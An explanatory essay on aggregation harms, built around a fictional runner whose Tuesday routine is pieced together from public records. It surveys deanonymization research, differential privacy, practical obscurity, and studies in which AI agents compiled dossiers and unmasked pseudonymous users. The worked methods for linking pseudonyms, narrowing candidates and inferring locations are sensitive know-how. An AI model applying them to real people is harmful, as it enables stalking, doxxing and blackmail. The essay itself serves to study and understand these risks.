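# Aggregation harms: how capable AI can do damage by combining true, public facts

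## What an aggregation harm is and how it differs from an error

An aggregation harm comes from combining pieces of information about a person, none of which would do that harm alone. It differs from an error because every piece, and the conclusion drawn from them, can be true. Privacy lawyers and statisticians have worked on the problem for decades. It has become more pressing because AI systems can now cheaply do the searching and combining that used to need an investigator.

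Joan Pruitt is a fictional example. A trail race publishes her name, town and finishing time. Her children's school newsletter announces that the orchestra rehearses on Tuesdays from five to seven, and thanks her husband for driving the players and staying to help. The county property record lists her as the owner of a house at the edge of a reservoir. On a running forum, under a pseudonym, she gives her time in that race to the second and writes that the best hour of her week is the loop she runs from her back gate while her family is at rehearsal.

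Nobody would learn much from any one of these. But the finishing time ties the pseudonym to her name, a step that researchers call linkage. The newsletter shows that "while the family is at rehearsal" means Tuesday between five and seven, and the property record shows where the back gate is. A stranger now knows where Pruitt is alone every Tuesday in term time. The stranger inferred this from the sources, none of which includes it. The facts and the inference are all correct, and a more careful stranger would only have worked out the path more exactly.

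The school did nothing unusual. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls publishers like it "unwitting enablers". According to the paper, universities, employers and community groups publish such items to promote or inform, and see no privacy problem because no single item is sensitive.

Someone like Pruitt was protected mostly because nobody would bother to gather the facts about him. An AI agent can do much of that work. It is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that uses tools such as web search and carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. It runs a search, uses the results to choose the next one, and continues until it has an answer. The agent that Chen and colleagues built starts from a full name and an employer, uses each new fact to generate further searches, and compiles a dossier on the person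 from many sources, updating or deleting entries when better evidence turns up. Agents are rapidly becoming more powerful and more common, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), and Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* that theirs matched professional investigators at 18 times lower cost.

### The four conditions

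A harm to a person is an aggregation harm when four things hold:

- Each input is true.
- Each input was lawfully available to whoever combined them.
- No input would do the harm on its own.
- The combination does the harm or makes it possible.

The conditions concern the number of pieces of information, and one document can contain several. Chen and colleagues repeat an example in which a blogger complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on her commute, mentions a bra size and recalls watching *Twin Peaks* after school. From these details, a language model can infer that the blogger is a woman aged 45 to 50 who lives in Melbourne. Chen and colleagues sort facts into three tiers: those a source states outright, those implied by the context of a single source, and those an agent can find only by correlating several sources. An aggregation harm can arise in the second and third tiers, which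 both require inference.

*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) defines a closely related harm, "compositional privacy leakage", which can occur when several AI agents each hold part of the data. An attacker asks one agent which customer numbers belong to which names, another about purchases and a third about insurance claims. Each answer is true and looks innocuous, but together they can reveal information about a customer's health. The logic is the same as in Pruitt's case, although customer files are not public the way a race result is. Whether such a case meets the availability condition depends on whether the attacker had a right to ask.

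The best-known legal account of aggregation comes from Daniel Solove, a law professor at George Washington University who published a taxonomy of privacy problems in 2006. He writes that aggregation can create a problem because combined data may reveal facts that a person "did not expect to be known when providing the data". He lists it separately from disclosure, which spreads true information, and from distortion, which spreads false information. Unlike his definition, the four conditions do not depend on what the person expected, because Pruitt would be in the same danger if she had foreseen it. Solove also treats aggregation as not bad in itself, which seems right, since biographers combine public facts too.

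María Angel and Ryan Calo object that the taxonomy offers no useful way to decide what counts as a privacy problem. Solove (2026), in *Against Privacy Essentialism*, replies that strict definitions of privacy do more damage, because courts and legislators then overlook harms that fall outside them. Identifying an aggregation harm does not require settling this dispute, because the test is whether combining the facts hurt someone, whatever the law calls the injury.

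People seem to find combining facts more invasive. Chen and colleagues asked 60 participants to rate how invasive it would be for a stranger to discover various facts about them. Participants rated inferred facts as more invasive than stated ones, and facts assembled across sources as the most invasive. But they disagreed about whether investigating public information violates privacy at all, with answers ranging from "not an invasion" to "severe invasion". The survey measured feelings about scenarios rather than damage, and it leaves open whether combining public facts wrongs anyone.

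### Aggregation harms and error harms

Most public discussion of what AI systems do to individuals concerns error harms, which come from false outputs. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, reports on an innocent 38-year-old man who lost $45,000 and, for a time, contact with his daughter after a botched investigation in Jacksonville. His is one of a string of wrongful arrests involving faulty use of facial recognition.

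A false output can also combine true details with invented ones. When a Norwegian man asked ChatGPT who he was, it falsely said he had murdered two of his sons and tried to kill the third. Euronews (2025) reported that the number and gender of his children and the name of his home town were correct. These true details made the false story worse because they identified him.

| | The output is true | The output is false |
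|---|---|---|
| **A single fact** | A clinic worker tells a patient's employer about her diagnosis. | Police arrest a man because of a wrong facial recognition match. |
| **A combination** | Four public records show where Joan Pruitt is alone on Tuesdays. | A chatbot attaches an invented murder to a man's real family and home town. |

The error in the right-hand column has an obvious remedy. The privacy group noyb, which brought the Norwegian man's complaint, describes his case in *AI hallucinations*. In that account, the lawyer Joakim Söderberg argues that European law requires personal data to be accurate and lets people have false data corrected. Pruitt has nothing to correct, because if she wrote to the race organizers, the school, the county and the forum, each could answer that its record was right.

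Four other kinds of AI harm are easily confused with aggregation harms. In a data breach, someone obtains records that were never lawfully available, and a single leaked conversation can do the damage without being combined with anything else. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) cites a database of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that security researchers found open to the internet in January 2025. It held more than a million log lines, which included users' chats, and anyone could reach it only because the company had made a mistake.

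A model can also repeat personal data that it memorized in training. Mireshghallah and Li describe a model that does this as a data store, and one that aggregates as a search engine. Chen and colleagues saw the difference when they asked five models about 30 consenting researchers. Without web access, the models produced almost no correct facts, though three of them refused most of the requests. Memorization has nonetheless received far more attention than aggregation. Of 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025, Mireshghallah and Li assign 48.4% to memorized training data and 0.2% to aggregation.

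Biased classification means that a system misjudges one group more often than another, and engineers can try to even out the error rates. A system that compiled dossiers on everyone with equal accuracy would not be biased in this sense, but it would harm Pruitt just as much.

Help with dangerous technical knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more transmissible, can have the same structure as an aggregation harm, because a model may assemble a procedure from individually harmless papers. But the result is a method, and its victims could be anyone. Developers can also train a model to refuse certain subjects, whereas a request about an orchestra's rehearsal times contains no dangerous subject to refuse.

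### Three hard cases

In October 2026 people online went looking for seven men accused in a lawsuit of raping a student at Cornell University. The Straits Times' *Online ‘witch hunt’ sweeps up Asians misidentified as Cornell rape accused* (2026) reports that they misidentified men who shared a name with one of the accused. One was a finance professional who had graduated from Cornell four years before the alleged attack. He received threats, and said that a woman had posted his phone number and his parents' address. An AI agent could make the same mistake as the people who searched for the accused.

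Nearly everything in such a profile may be correct, including the name, university and phone number, but the claim that the graduate and the accused are the same person is false. The case still meets the truth condition if it is read literally, because each record is true of somebody. The condition therefore has to cover the claims that join the records as well as the records themselves. A useful test is whether correcting the link would remove the harm. For the graduate it largely would, since nobody would have threatened him without the false link. His is therefore an error harm, though accurate contact details made it much worse. If the sleuths had found the right man and sent a crowd to his door, he would still have been harmed, and there would have been no false link to correct.

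A different difficulty arises when one of the facts was already sensitive. It helps to separate how sensitive a fact is by itself from how far it could help identify someone when combined with outside information, as *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (2026) does by rating attributes in photographs on a separate scale for each. Suppose Pruitt had also described a serious illness on a patients' forum under another pseudonym. The illness is highly sensitive, but the post harms nobody as long as nobody can tell whose illness it is. Whoever links it to her name does the harm, and the four conditions hold. If a newspaper had already printed her name beside the diagnosis, the harm of that disclosure would have come from a single fact. A search that finds the article would spread that fact further without combining it with anything.

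"On its own" is also ambiguous because readers differ in what they already know. A former colleague who knows where Pruitt lives and when she likes to run needs only the newsletter. He is still combining facts, but some of them are in his memory. Statisticians call this side information. In 1977 Tore Dalenius proposed that a database should let nobody learn anything about an individual that they could not learn without it. Dwork and Naor proved in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* that no useful database can meet a natural formal version of that goal, because an adversary may hold side information. A school cannot know what every reader of its newsletter already knows, so "on its own" has to mean "to a reader who knows nothing else about the person."

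Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021) argue in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* that a correct guess about someone, drawn from general statistics, does not in itself violate their privacy. They were defending the US Census Bureau against a paper that had predicted voters' ethnicity from surname and address and taken its success as a sign of weak privacy protection. They compare this with medical studies showing that smoking causes cancer, which let anyone who hears that a Mr. S smokes conclude that his risk is high. The studies did not violate his privacy, they argue, because to hold otherwise "is to define science to be a privacy attack".

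This argument convincingly defends whoever publishes the statistics, but it does not cover an employer who learns that Mr. S smokes, applies the pattern and turns him down for a job. Both the pattern and the fact that he smokes are true, and so is the conclusion about his risk, yet combining them harms him in a way that neither would alone. Many guesses also rest on clues about one individual rather than a pattern in a population. The agent that Paleka and colleagues tested worked out a volunteer's home address from his family's email domain, which abbreviated the street name and house number. The volunteer commented, "I don't think this is recorded anywhere on the internet."

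That guess was right. If it had been wrong, the same procedure would have pointed to a stranger's house, and any resulting harm would have been an error harm. The two categories classify outcomes, so whoever is compiling the dossier may not know which one a given line will fall into.

### Exposure and use

The last of the four conditions covers both harm that the combination does and harm that it makes possible, because a dossier can lead to exposure, when someone learns the fact, and to use, when someone acts on it. Solove reserves "exposure" for revealing nudity, grief or bodily functions, but the word has a wider sense here. Pruitt is exposed if a neighbour stumbles on her routine, even if the neighbour then forgets it. A man who waits for her on the reservoir path has used what he learned.

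In *The Boundaries of Privacy Harm* (2011), the legal scholar Ryan Calo draws a similar line. He divides most privacy harms into the unwanted perception of being observed, with the anxiety or embarrassment it brings, and the unanticipated or coerced use of information against the person it concerns. If Pruitt never finds out that someone has compiled facts about her Tuesdays, her case falls into neither category until someone acts on them, although she is already less safe. People can dispute whether that stage is a harm or only a risk, but the definition covers it either way because it includes the words "makes it possible".

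Aggregated information is used mainly for surveillance and manipulation, but it has many other uses. Mireshghallah and Li show a research tool finding the name of someone's cat in a comment hidden in a web page's code, which matters because people often use pets' names to answer password recovery questions. Another use is blackmail. Solove points out that the threat of disclosure does harm by giving the blackmailer control over the victim, even if the blackmailer never tells anyone.

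In surveillance, someone keeps watching. A police force, an employer or a former partner, for example, might check the forum each week and notice when the routine changes. In manipulation, someone uses what they know about a person to steer what she does. A company that sells personal alarms could ring Pruitt at a quarter past seven on a Tuesday in November, when she has just come in from a dark path, and give her an entirely true account of attacks on women running alone.

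## How harmless facts combine into a revealing one

Facts about a person combine through linkage and inference, as in Joan Pruitt's case, and through narrowing, which reduces the number of people a description could fit. Linkage often depends on narrowing. Pruitt's finishing time linked the forum account to her name because only one runner in the results had that time.

### Linkage

Anyone can link two records that share enough details, even if one of them contains no name. In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, Sweeney (2000) describes buying the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for $20. The list gave each voter's name, address, ZIP code, birth date and sex. Most states were also collecting hospital records, and many gave copies to researchers or sold them to companies. Those copies had no names, but they often included the patient's ZIP code, birth date and sex.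 Anyone with both files could use these three details to match names to diagnoses. Sweeney calls such a combination of details a quasi-identifier.

She later tried the method on volunteers who had shared their DNA data with the Personal Genome Project. According to Schneier on Security's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013), 579 of the 1,130 volunteers had given all three details, and her team identified 241 of them by name. The project confirmed that 97% of the names were right, allowing for nicknames.

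### Narrowing

Suppose that Pruitt's town has 100,000 residents. One in 200 ran the trail race, which leaves 500 candidates. One in 50 has a child in a school orchestra, which leaves 2,000, and one in 100 lives beside the reservoir, which leaves 1,000. Each description fits a crowd. But if the traits are independent, so that having one makes the others neither more nor less likely, the proportions multiply:

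100,000 × 1/200 × 1/50 × 1/100 = 0.1

In ten such towns, about one person would fit all three descriptions by chance. Pruitt fits them, so she is probably the only person in town who does.

Real traits are seldom independent. People who live beside a reservoir with a good path around it probably run more than their neighbours. If 100 of the 500 runners live there, instead of the five that independence predicts, the expected number who also have a child in an orchestra is two, 20 times as many as before. If all the runners lived there, the address would not rule out any of them, and ten candidates would remain.

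Correlation can also make a combination rarer. Sweeney describes a Chicago ZIP code that was mainly a retirement community, where fewer than 12 residents were under 65. Being under 65 is common, but in that ZIP code it nearly identified someone. She concludes that one cannot in general calculate the frequency of a combination from the frequencies of its parts.

Researchers often measure in bits how much a fact narrows the set of candidates. Each bit halves the set, and a fact that is true of a proportion p of the population carries −log₂ p bits. The three facts about Pruitt carry about 20 bits in total if they are independent. Singling out one person among 100,000 takes fewer than 17 bits, and singling out one among the world's 8.2 billion people takes about 33, because 2³³ is roughly 8.6 billion.

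When facts are correlated, each new fact adds only the information that the known ones don't already provide. EFF, a digital rights group, uses star signs as an example. Learning that a stranger is a Capricorn gives 3.58 bits of information. It gives only 1.63 bits to someone who knows that the stranger was born in December, and none to someone who knows the birthday.

John D. Cook's *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* calculates that ZIP code, sex and birth date together carry 29.7 bits of information, and 29 would be enough to distinguish everyone in the US. That calculation assumes the three are independent. Sweeney instead used 1990 census counts of the people in each age band in each ZIP code. She compared each count with the number of possible combinations of birth date and sex in that band, which is 4,380 for people aged 19 to 24. If a band had no more people than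 combinations, she counted everyone in it as probably unique. The total was 216 million of 248 million people, or 87%. With the town in place of the ZIP code, it was 53%.

Her counting rule was generous, because if 4,000 people fall at random into 4,380 combinations, only about 40% of them have a combination to themselves. This may partly explain why Golle, in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, arrived at 63% from the 2000 census. Even on his figure, three ordinary details single out most Americans.

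Tastes can identify people, as demographics can. In 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. It removed the names but left the ratings and dates. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, tested how much someone would need to know about a subscriber to find her record. They gave an algorithm a few ratings from a randomly chosen record, some of them deliberately wrong, and had it search the whole file for a match. The algorithm gave more weight to obscure films and accepted a match only if the best candidate scored well above the second best. It could single out 99% of records from eight ratings, even if two were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. Two ratings were enough for 68% if the dates were right to within three days.

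Narayanan and Shmatikov then compared the file with public reviews by a few dozen users of the film site IMDb, and found very strong matches for two of them. Nobody confirmed the matches, and the sample was too small to show what share of users would be at risk. But if the matches were correct, these two people had unknowingly exposed all their Netflix ratings, including those of political and religious films, by publishing a few opinions about films.

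Movements are even more distinctive. In *Unique in the Crowd*, de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues (2013) studied 15 months of phone records from 1.5 million people, which showed each person's nearest antenna hour by hour. Knowing four places where someone had been, and when, was enough to single out 95% of them. Making the data coarser helped little, because uniqueness fell only with about the tenth root of the resolution. By that formula, data ten times coarser would keep about four-fifths of the uniqueness.

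Critics replied that people stand out in these studies because the files are small. One critic, El Emam, estimated that only about 1% would be unique in a file of some 20 million. In *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) tested his method on data where they could check the result. From a sample of 200,000 people, it predicted that two points would single out 30% of a million people, but the true figure was about 70%. Their own model estimates that four points would single out 93% of 60 million people, though the minimum they could prove was only 22%. The share also varies between places. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* puts it at nearly 75% in Shenzhen.

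To put a name to a unique record, someone must still know from another source, perhaps a person's posts, where that person was on four occasions, and match this to the record. All these studies also relied on data in tables, whereas language models can now match people from ordinary prose, as Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) showed in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*.

### Inference

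An AI can infer something about a person without a list of candidates, by combining a detail about them with general knowledge. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) is the source of the blogger's remark about a "hook turn". OpenAI's GPT-4 could place the writer in Melbourne because drivers there are known for this manoeuvre and the city's traffic rules are public.

Staab and colleagues tested nine models on 520 real Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments. The researchers first read the profiles and recorded whichever of eight attributes they could, such as age, income and place of birth. Unlike the models, they could see which forum each comment came from and use a search engine for the harder cases. GPT-4 matched their answer 85.5% of the time on its first guess and 95.2% of the time within three guesses. Its first guess matched 86.2% of the time for location and 62.5%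 for income.

These results are for 2023 models, so they are better read as a minimum for current ones. They also measure agreement with careful human readers, who may have been wrong about some of the strangers.

Staab and colleagues ran the comments through a commercial tool that removed the places, dates, ages and organizations it detected. GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time, partly because local phrases remained in the text.

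An inferred fact can then be used for narrowing and linkage. Chen and colleagues describe a student who posts a screenshot of an acceptance email from a 2025 security conference, with the identifying details masked, and says it is for her "first paper". In another post she praises the food near campus, and the platform shows the city she is posting from. That city has only one university, so an agent can infer where she studies. The conference publishes its accepted papers with authors and affiliations, and if only one first author is from that university, the agent can find her name.

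The agent has to assume that "first paper" means she was the first author, which is likely but not certain. If she was the third author, the agent would name somebody else.

### Why no fact is harmless by itself

The same arithmetic shows how little a fact's harm depends on the fact alone. Let h be a function that takes a set of facts and gives the harm a stranger could do by knowing them. For Pruitt, let h be the chance that a stranger who picks at random among the people who fit the facts picks her. It runs from 0 to 1, and for the independent traits in the town example it takes these values:

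| What the stranger knows | Other people expected to fit | h |
|---|---|---|
| She ran the race | 500 | 0.002 |
| Her child is in an orchestra | 2,000 | 0.0005 |
| She lives by the reservoir | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| Race and orchestra | 10 | 0.1 |
| Race and reservoir | 5 | 0.2 |
| Orchestra and reservoir | 20 | 0.05 |
| All three | 0.1 | 0.95 |

The values for the single facts add up to 0.0035, but the value for the whole set is 0.95. What a fact f contributes therefore depends on the set K of facts that the stranger already has:

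contribution of f = h(K and f together) − h(K)

Knowing about the orchestra adds 0.0005 to h for a stranger who knows nothing else, but 0.75, or 1,500 times as much, for one who already knows about the race and the reservoir. Whichever fact arrives last completes the set, so it would be misleading to call the newsletter the harmful item. A true fact can also reduce h. For example, if Pruitt posted that she now runs with a friend, her Tuesday runs would be safer.

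The value of each single fact can even be exactly zero. Suppose a safe opens with the code 7305. One web page shows 2981, which somebody chose at random, and another shows 5424. Adding the two numbers digit by digit and dropping any tens gives the code. Either number alone is useless to a thief, and even careful inspection of 2981 would not show that it was dangerous.

So nobody can certify a fact as harmless in isolation, because that would have to hold for every K that any reader has now or might acquire later. Narayanan and Shmatikov similarly argue that a publisher of film ratings cannot divide the columns in advance into identifying and harmless ones, because what an adversary knows may differ from one target to the next. They also point out that K grows over time. Once someone has tied a subscriber's ratings to her name, she can no longer mention those films under a new pseudonym without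 risking being identified.

Most facts are never combined with the others that would make them dangerous, and a school can still make a sensible guess about what readers of its newsletter are likely to know. But nothing about the newsletter itself guarantees that the guess is right. The law professor Orin Kerr uses the same point against the mosaic theory, the legal idea that a set of items can deserve protection even if no single item does.

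### Keeping a budget

Published statistics can reveal a fact about one person when they are combined. Suppose a company reports each week how many of its employees are pregnant. One count doesn't expose anybody. But if the count rises from 11 to 12 in a week when one woman joined and nothing else changed, her colleagues can work out that she is pregnant. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each count, so that a rise of one could easily be due to chance.

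A release guarantees a privacy loss of at most e if including or leaving out any one person's data changes the probability of every possible result by a factor of at most exp(e), where exp is the exponential function. With e = 0.1, the factor is about 1.1. A result that had a 10% chance without the new employee's data would have a chance of about 9% to 11% with it, so someone who sees that result learns little about her.

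When the company publishes again with fresh noise, the factors multiply, so the losses add. Under this composition rule, k releases with a loss of e each have a total loss of at most k times e. Ten releases at 0.1 have a total loss of at most 1, which allows a factor of 2.7. For a hundred releases the limit is 10, which allows a factor of about 22,000 and gives hardly any protection. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2015) works out exactly how far the guarantee can weaken as queries accumulate, even when each query depends on the earlier answers.

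Unlike h, the composition rule lets a data holder work out a limit for all its releases together from the limits for each one. The holder can set a total, called a privacy budget, subtract each release's limit from it and stop releasing data when it runs out. The US Census Bureau and large technology companies have used differential privacy, according to NIST, the American standards agency.

This protection makes the results less accurate, though. The noise in a simple count is typically about 1/e, so a company that spreads a total privacy loss of 1 over 100 counts has to accept errors of around 100 in each. Data holders are therefore tempted to allow more privacy loss. *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2019) cites a finding that Apple's system allowed a loss of 16 per day, although researchers typically consider about 1 acceptable. By the composition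 rule, the total loss over a week could reach 112.

Nobody can keep such a budget for the open web. The method assumes a data holder who sees every release and can refuse the next one, but the race organizers, the school, the county and Pruitt herself all publish without consulting each other or adding noise. A race result with her exact time could not exist without her data, so no finite e covers it, and a single such item would exhaust any budget. Even if they all started counting today, they could not take back the copies others already hold. To stay within a budget for Pruitt, the county clerk would need to know what the school had printed that week and what Pruitt had written under a pseudonym unknown to the clerk. The clerk would then have to leave her name off the property record, or sometimes put a false one there.

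## Practical obscurity and what AI agents have done to it

Joan Pruitt had no privacy budget, but for years she hardly needed one because the race results, the newsletter and the property record were in different places, and a stranger would have needed hours of dull work to put them together. Lawyers call this protection practical obscurity. Information about a person is public, but finding and assembling it takes so much effort that almost nobody does it.

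### The Reporters Committee case

The idea entered American law through a dispute over criminal records. The FBI compiles reports from police forces and other agencies around the country into "rap sheets", which list a person's arrests, charges, convictions and time in prison. It has them on millions of people, according to FIRE's *United States Department of Justice et al. v. Reporters Committee for Freedom*. A CBS correspondent and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, a group that defends journalists' access to records, asked for the Medico brothers' rap sheets under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request documents from federal agencies. The FBI withheld some of the files on privacy grounds, and in 1979 the journalists sued.

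The case took ten years to reach the Supreme Court. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, more of the brothers died in the meantime, and the FBI then released their files. Only the rap sheet of Charles, the last living brother, remained in dispute.

Police logs and court files are often open to anyone, so most of what a rap sheet contains may already be public somewhere. The Court still found that Charles Medico had a privacy interest in keeping the compiled summary out of public hands, because few people would go from courthouse to courthouse to find the same entries. Schulz's *U.S. Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* similarly explains practical obscurity as a privacy interest in collections of details that are hard to locate one by one. The Court's unanimous ruling covered rap sheets in general, and the U.S. Department of Justice's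 *Reporters Committee Decided Broadly* (1989) called it a "strikingly broad victory" for the government.

The ruling gave Medico only narrow protection, though. It let a federal agency withhold its own compilation, but it did not stop a reporter from visiting the courthouses, or a company from sending clerks to copy the files and selling the result. The records were obscure because collecting them took work, and the Court only declined to let the FBI's computers do that work for the public. The ruling does not help Medico if somebody else's computers can do it.

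Obscurity also protects people whose records others have good reason to read. The journalists who lost the case were doing their job, and Schulz notes that the court took a narrow view of which public interests could justify disclosure. Preserving practical obscurity means accepting that it hides some wrongdoing as well as private details such as how Pruitt spends Tuesdays.

Search engines removed part of the effort. In 2014 the European Union's highest court ordered Google to stop listing an old newspaper notice about a man's debt. But someone still has to read the pages a search returns, tell the right Joan Pruitt from others with the same name, and notice that a newsletter and a forum post relate to the same person. A search for her name doesn't bring up her pseudonymous posts. Lermen and colleagues point out that deanonymization rarely affected ordinary pseudonymous accounts because the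 older methods needed either structured data or the time of skilled people, who spent it on valuable targets.

### When a person is worth investigating

A simple model shows what a fall in cost does. Let g be what a useful finding about someone would be worth to an investigator, q the chance that a search produces one, and c the cost of the search. The search is worthwhile on average when

q × g > c, which is the same as q > c/g

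The ratio c/g determines how strong a suspicion the investigator needs before starting a search. Suppose a blackmailer could get $2,000 out of a good secret. If a search costs $500, he should only search for people who have at least a one in four chance of hiding something he can use, so he needs a rumour or some inside knowledge. If a search costs $20, a one in 100 chance is enough, and he can work his way down a staff directory.

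The people in the directory haven't changed their behavior, and nobody has published anything new about them. They were safe because no one had a reason to single them out, but at a cost of $20, an investigator can now look into them without one.

The model also applies to searches with lawful purposes, and g need not be money. An obsessive former partner's g may be so high that he would have spent weeks on the search anyway. Practical obscurity didn't stop him from trying to find his victim, though it may have stopped him from succeeding. When searches take less effort, the people who lose most are those about whom many strangers are mildly curious, or from whom a stranger might make a little money.

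Suppose each search also exposes the blackmailer to legal risks that he values at $600. At the old price of $500 a search, he needs a 55% chance of success, because his total cost of $1,100 is 55% of $2,000. At the new price of $20, he still needs a 31% chance. The price of searching has fallen by 96%, but his threshold has fallen by less than half. Cheap searches therefore matter most to investigators who have little else to fear, such as a fraudster in a distant country or an employer who is breaking no law.

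### Three professionals and an agent

An agent's low price matters little if it finds less than a human investigator would, so Paleka and colleagues compared the two. They gave an agent and three professional investigators 88 questions about seven volunteers, on topics such as family, relationships and where the volunteers lived.

The professionals charged an average of $72 an hour, according to *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site. They could use their normal tools, including paid databases and AI services, and answered 55% of the questions correctly in about four hours per investigation, at an average cost of $284. The agent reached the same score for $16 and scored 78% when it spent $70. It also answered 15 questions that none of the three professionals had answered correctly.

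The professionals could also use AI, so the experiment compared people with AI help to an agent working alone, and most of the saving came from removing the person.

The agent's cost per answer rose as the facts got harder to find. The 88 questions covered seven volunteers, or between 12 and 13 questions each, so a score of 55% meant about seven correct answers per volunteer. The professionals' answers cost about $41 each and the agent's about $2.30. Going from 55% to 78% gave the agent roughly three more answers for another $54, or nearly $19 each. These harder answers cost about eight times as much as the easier ones, but still less than half the professionals' average.

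With only seven volunteers, one whose life was unusually public could have inflated the agent's score. But even if the agent had got every question about one volunteer wrong, its score would have fallen by only about 14 points, to 64%, so the conclusion that it did at least as well as the professionals looks safe. The 18-fold difference in price is less certain, because it depends on exactly where the agent's rising score crossed 55%.

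Antipov also reports that the professionals could not interview witnesses, visit places or use some sources that are not available online. A detective who can phone a neighbour may quickly learn something that no web page contains, so the comparison applies to research done from a desk.

### What people found in their dossiers

In the second part of the study, the agent worked without a list of questions. It received a volunteer's name and enough detail to distinguish the person from namesakes, then compiled whatever it could find. The researchers produced about 140 dossiers for roughly $100 each, averaging 12,800 words and 12 photographs. Eighty-nine volunteers read theirs in full and filled in a questionnaire.

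One reader learned that the agent had uncovered an affair by combining dates that were not embarrassing separately. Some traces dated a former relationship to 2017–2019, and others suggested that the current one might go back to 2017. The reader called the correlation correct and wrote that it "reveals infidelity I thought was well hidden". Another dossier named a woman's father, a colonel, although she said that neither of them had ever publicly mentioned being related. In a third, a man read about his father's disappearance from the family home, which most of his friends did not know about.

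The agent used social networks, public registers, photographs and technical traces that most people don't know they leave. It also had access to commercial databases, which Antipov says included services for searching data from past leaks. Leaked records were never lawfully available, so a harm that depends on them doesn't meet the second of the four conditions for an aggregation harm. The home address that the agent worked out from a family's email domain easily meets that condition. The difference may not matter much to the victim, but the dossiers as a whole show what an agent can do with all the data it can reach, only some of which is lawful and public.

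Readers gave their dossiers an average of 8.2 out of 10 for accuracy. The median reader found 11 surprising items. According to Antipov, about 80% saw at least one item that they considered extremely difficult to find. *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, instead reports that at least one finding shocked these 80%. This is a different claim, since a fact can be easy to find and still shock the person it concerns. In both accounts, 27% of readers thought the information could do serious harm.

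Readers also estimated how long a person would need to produce something comparable. The median answer was 30 hours, and 12% doubted that a specialist could do it at all. These estimates are less reliable than the accuracy ratings, because people know whether a statement about their own life is true but have no special insight into how long a stranger would take to discover it.

All the subjects were volunteers, which could bias the results in either direction. People with much to hide are unlikely to volunteer, so 27% may be too low for the general population. But people who sign up for a study of online privacy may have more of their lives online than most, which would overstate the agent's ability. The questionnaire results also exclude about 50 volunteers who did not finish it, perhaps because they were bored or disliked what they saw.

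### Errors

Nearly everyone who reviewed a dossier, 97%, found at least one mistake in it. That sounds hard to square with a score of 8.2 out of 10, but long documents make it almost inevitable. In a closer check of 20 people's dossiers, about 3% of the statements were false, and nobody could settle another 2% either way. If each statement has a 3% chance of being false, independently of the others, the chance that a dossier with n statements contains at least one error is

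1 − 0.97ⁿ

This reaches 97% at about 115 statements, and a text of 12,800 words can easily contain more than that.

Some of the mistakes were comic. The agent mistook a family's cat, which had its own Facebook account, for a volunteer's sister. Other mistakes could have hurt someone, such as when it wrongly accused one volunteer of exaggerating their achievements, a charge the volunteer said could end a career. According to 爱范儿, assessors thought that 13% of the false statements they considered could cause serious harm. A false statement is also more credible when the ones around it are true, because a reader who has confirmed the first 20 claims about a job applicant is unlikely to check the 21st.

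So a single dossier can do both kinds of harm. The false accusation is an error harm, and correcting it would help. But the affair, the colonel and the home address would remain in a dossier with no errors, and safety work that concentrates on accuracy can miss them.

### Decoys

If investigating people gets easier, they might plant false clues to make it harder again. The researchers tried this with one volunteer. 爱范儿 reports that the false clues included an invented girlfriend thanked in a paper's acknowledgements, a wrong birth year and home town on a social network, and slightly altered internship dates on LinkedIn.

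The agent compared the clues with other sources and noted in the dossier that the volunteer was practising deliberate, mild obfuscation. Only the clue about a girlfriend had any effect, and the agent spent an extra 5% of its budget looking into her. A test with one person cannot show that decoys never work, and someone who had planted them for years might do better. But the result makes sense, because an agent can check false clues against each other and against everything that employers, relatives and friends have published, and the person who plants them controls only a small part of that.

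The attempt also revealed to the agent that someone with an otherwise ordinary set of records was trying to hide.

### Naming the writer of a pseudonymous account

The dossiers started from a name. Pruitt posts about her weekly run from an account that doesn't show her name, so a stranger who reads the posts has to work out who she is from what they say. Lermen and colleagues tested this kind of identification in February 2026. Three of them, including Lermen and Paleka, later worked on the dossier study, so the two sets of results do not come from independent groups.

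The researchers needed to know each user's real identity to check the results, but they did not want to unmask users of Reddit or Hacker News, a technology forum, who had chosen to be anonymous. They therefore studied 338 Hacker News users whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. A language model summarized what each had written and removed names, links and usernames. An agent with web access then tried to identify the users.

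The agent named 226 of the 338 targets correctly and 25 wrongly, and abstained in about a quarter of cases. Its recall, the share of all targets it named correctly, was 67%. Its precision, the share of its answers that were right, was 90%. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, or $1.50 to $6 per correct name. On two smaller groups of Reddit users, recall was between 25% and 52%.

People who link to their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide, and the researchers acknowledge that most real pseudonymous accounts would be much harder to identify. A small additional test came closer to real conditions. The AI company Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, after removing some identifying details. The agent tried to identify the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, and it named 11. The researchers judged nine of those names correct, though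 they had no list of true names to confirm it. For the other 22, the agent refused or gave no answer.

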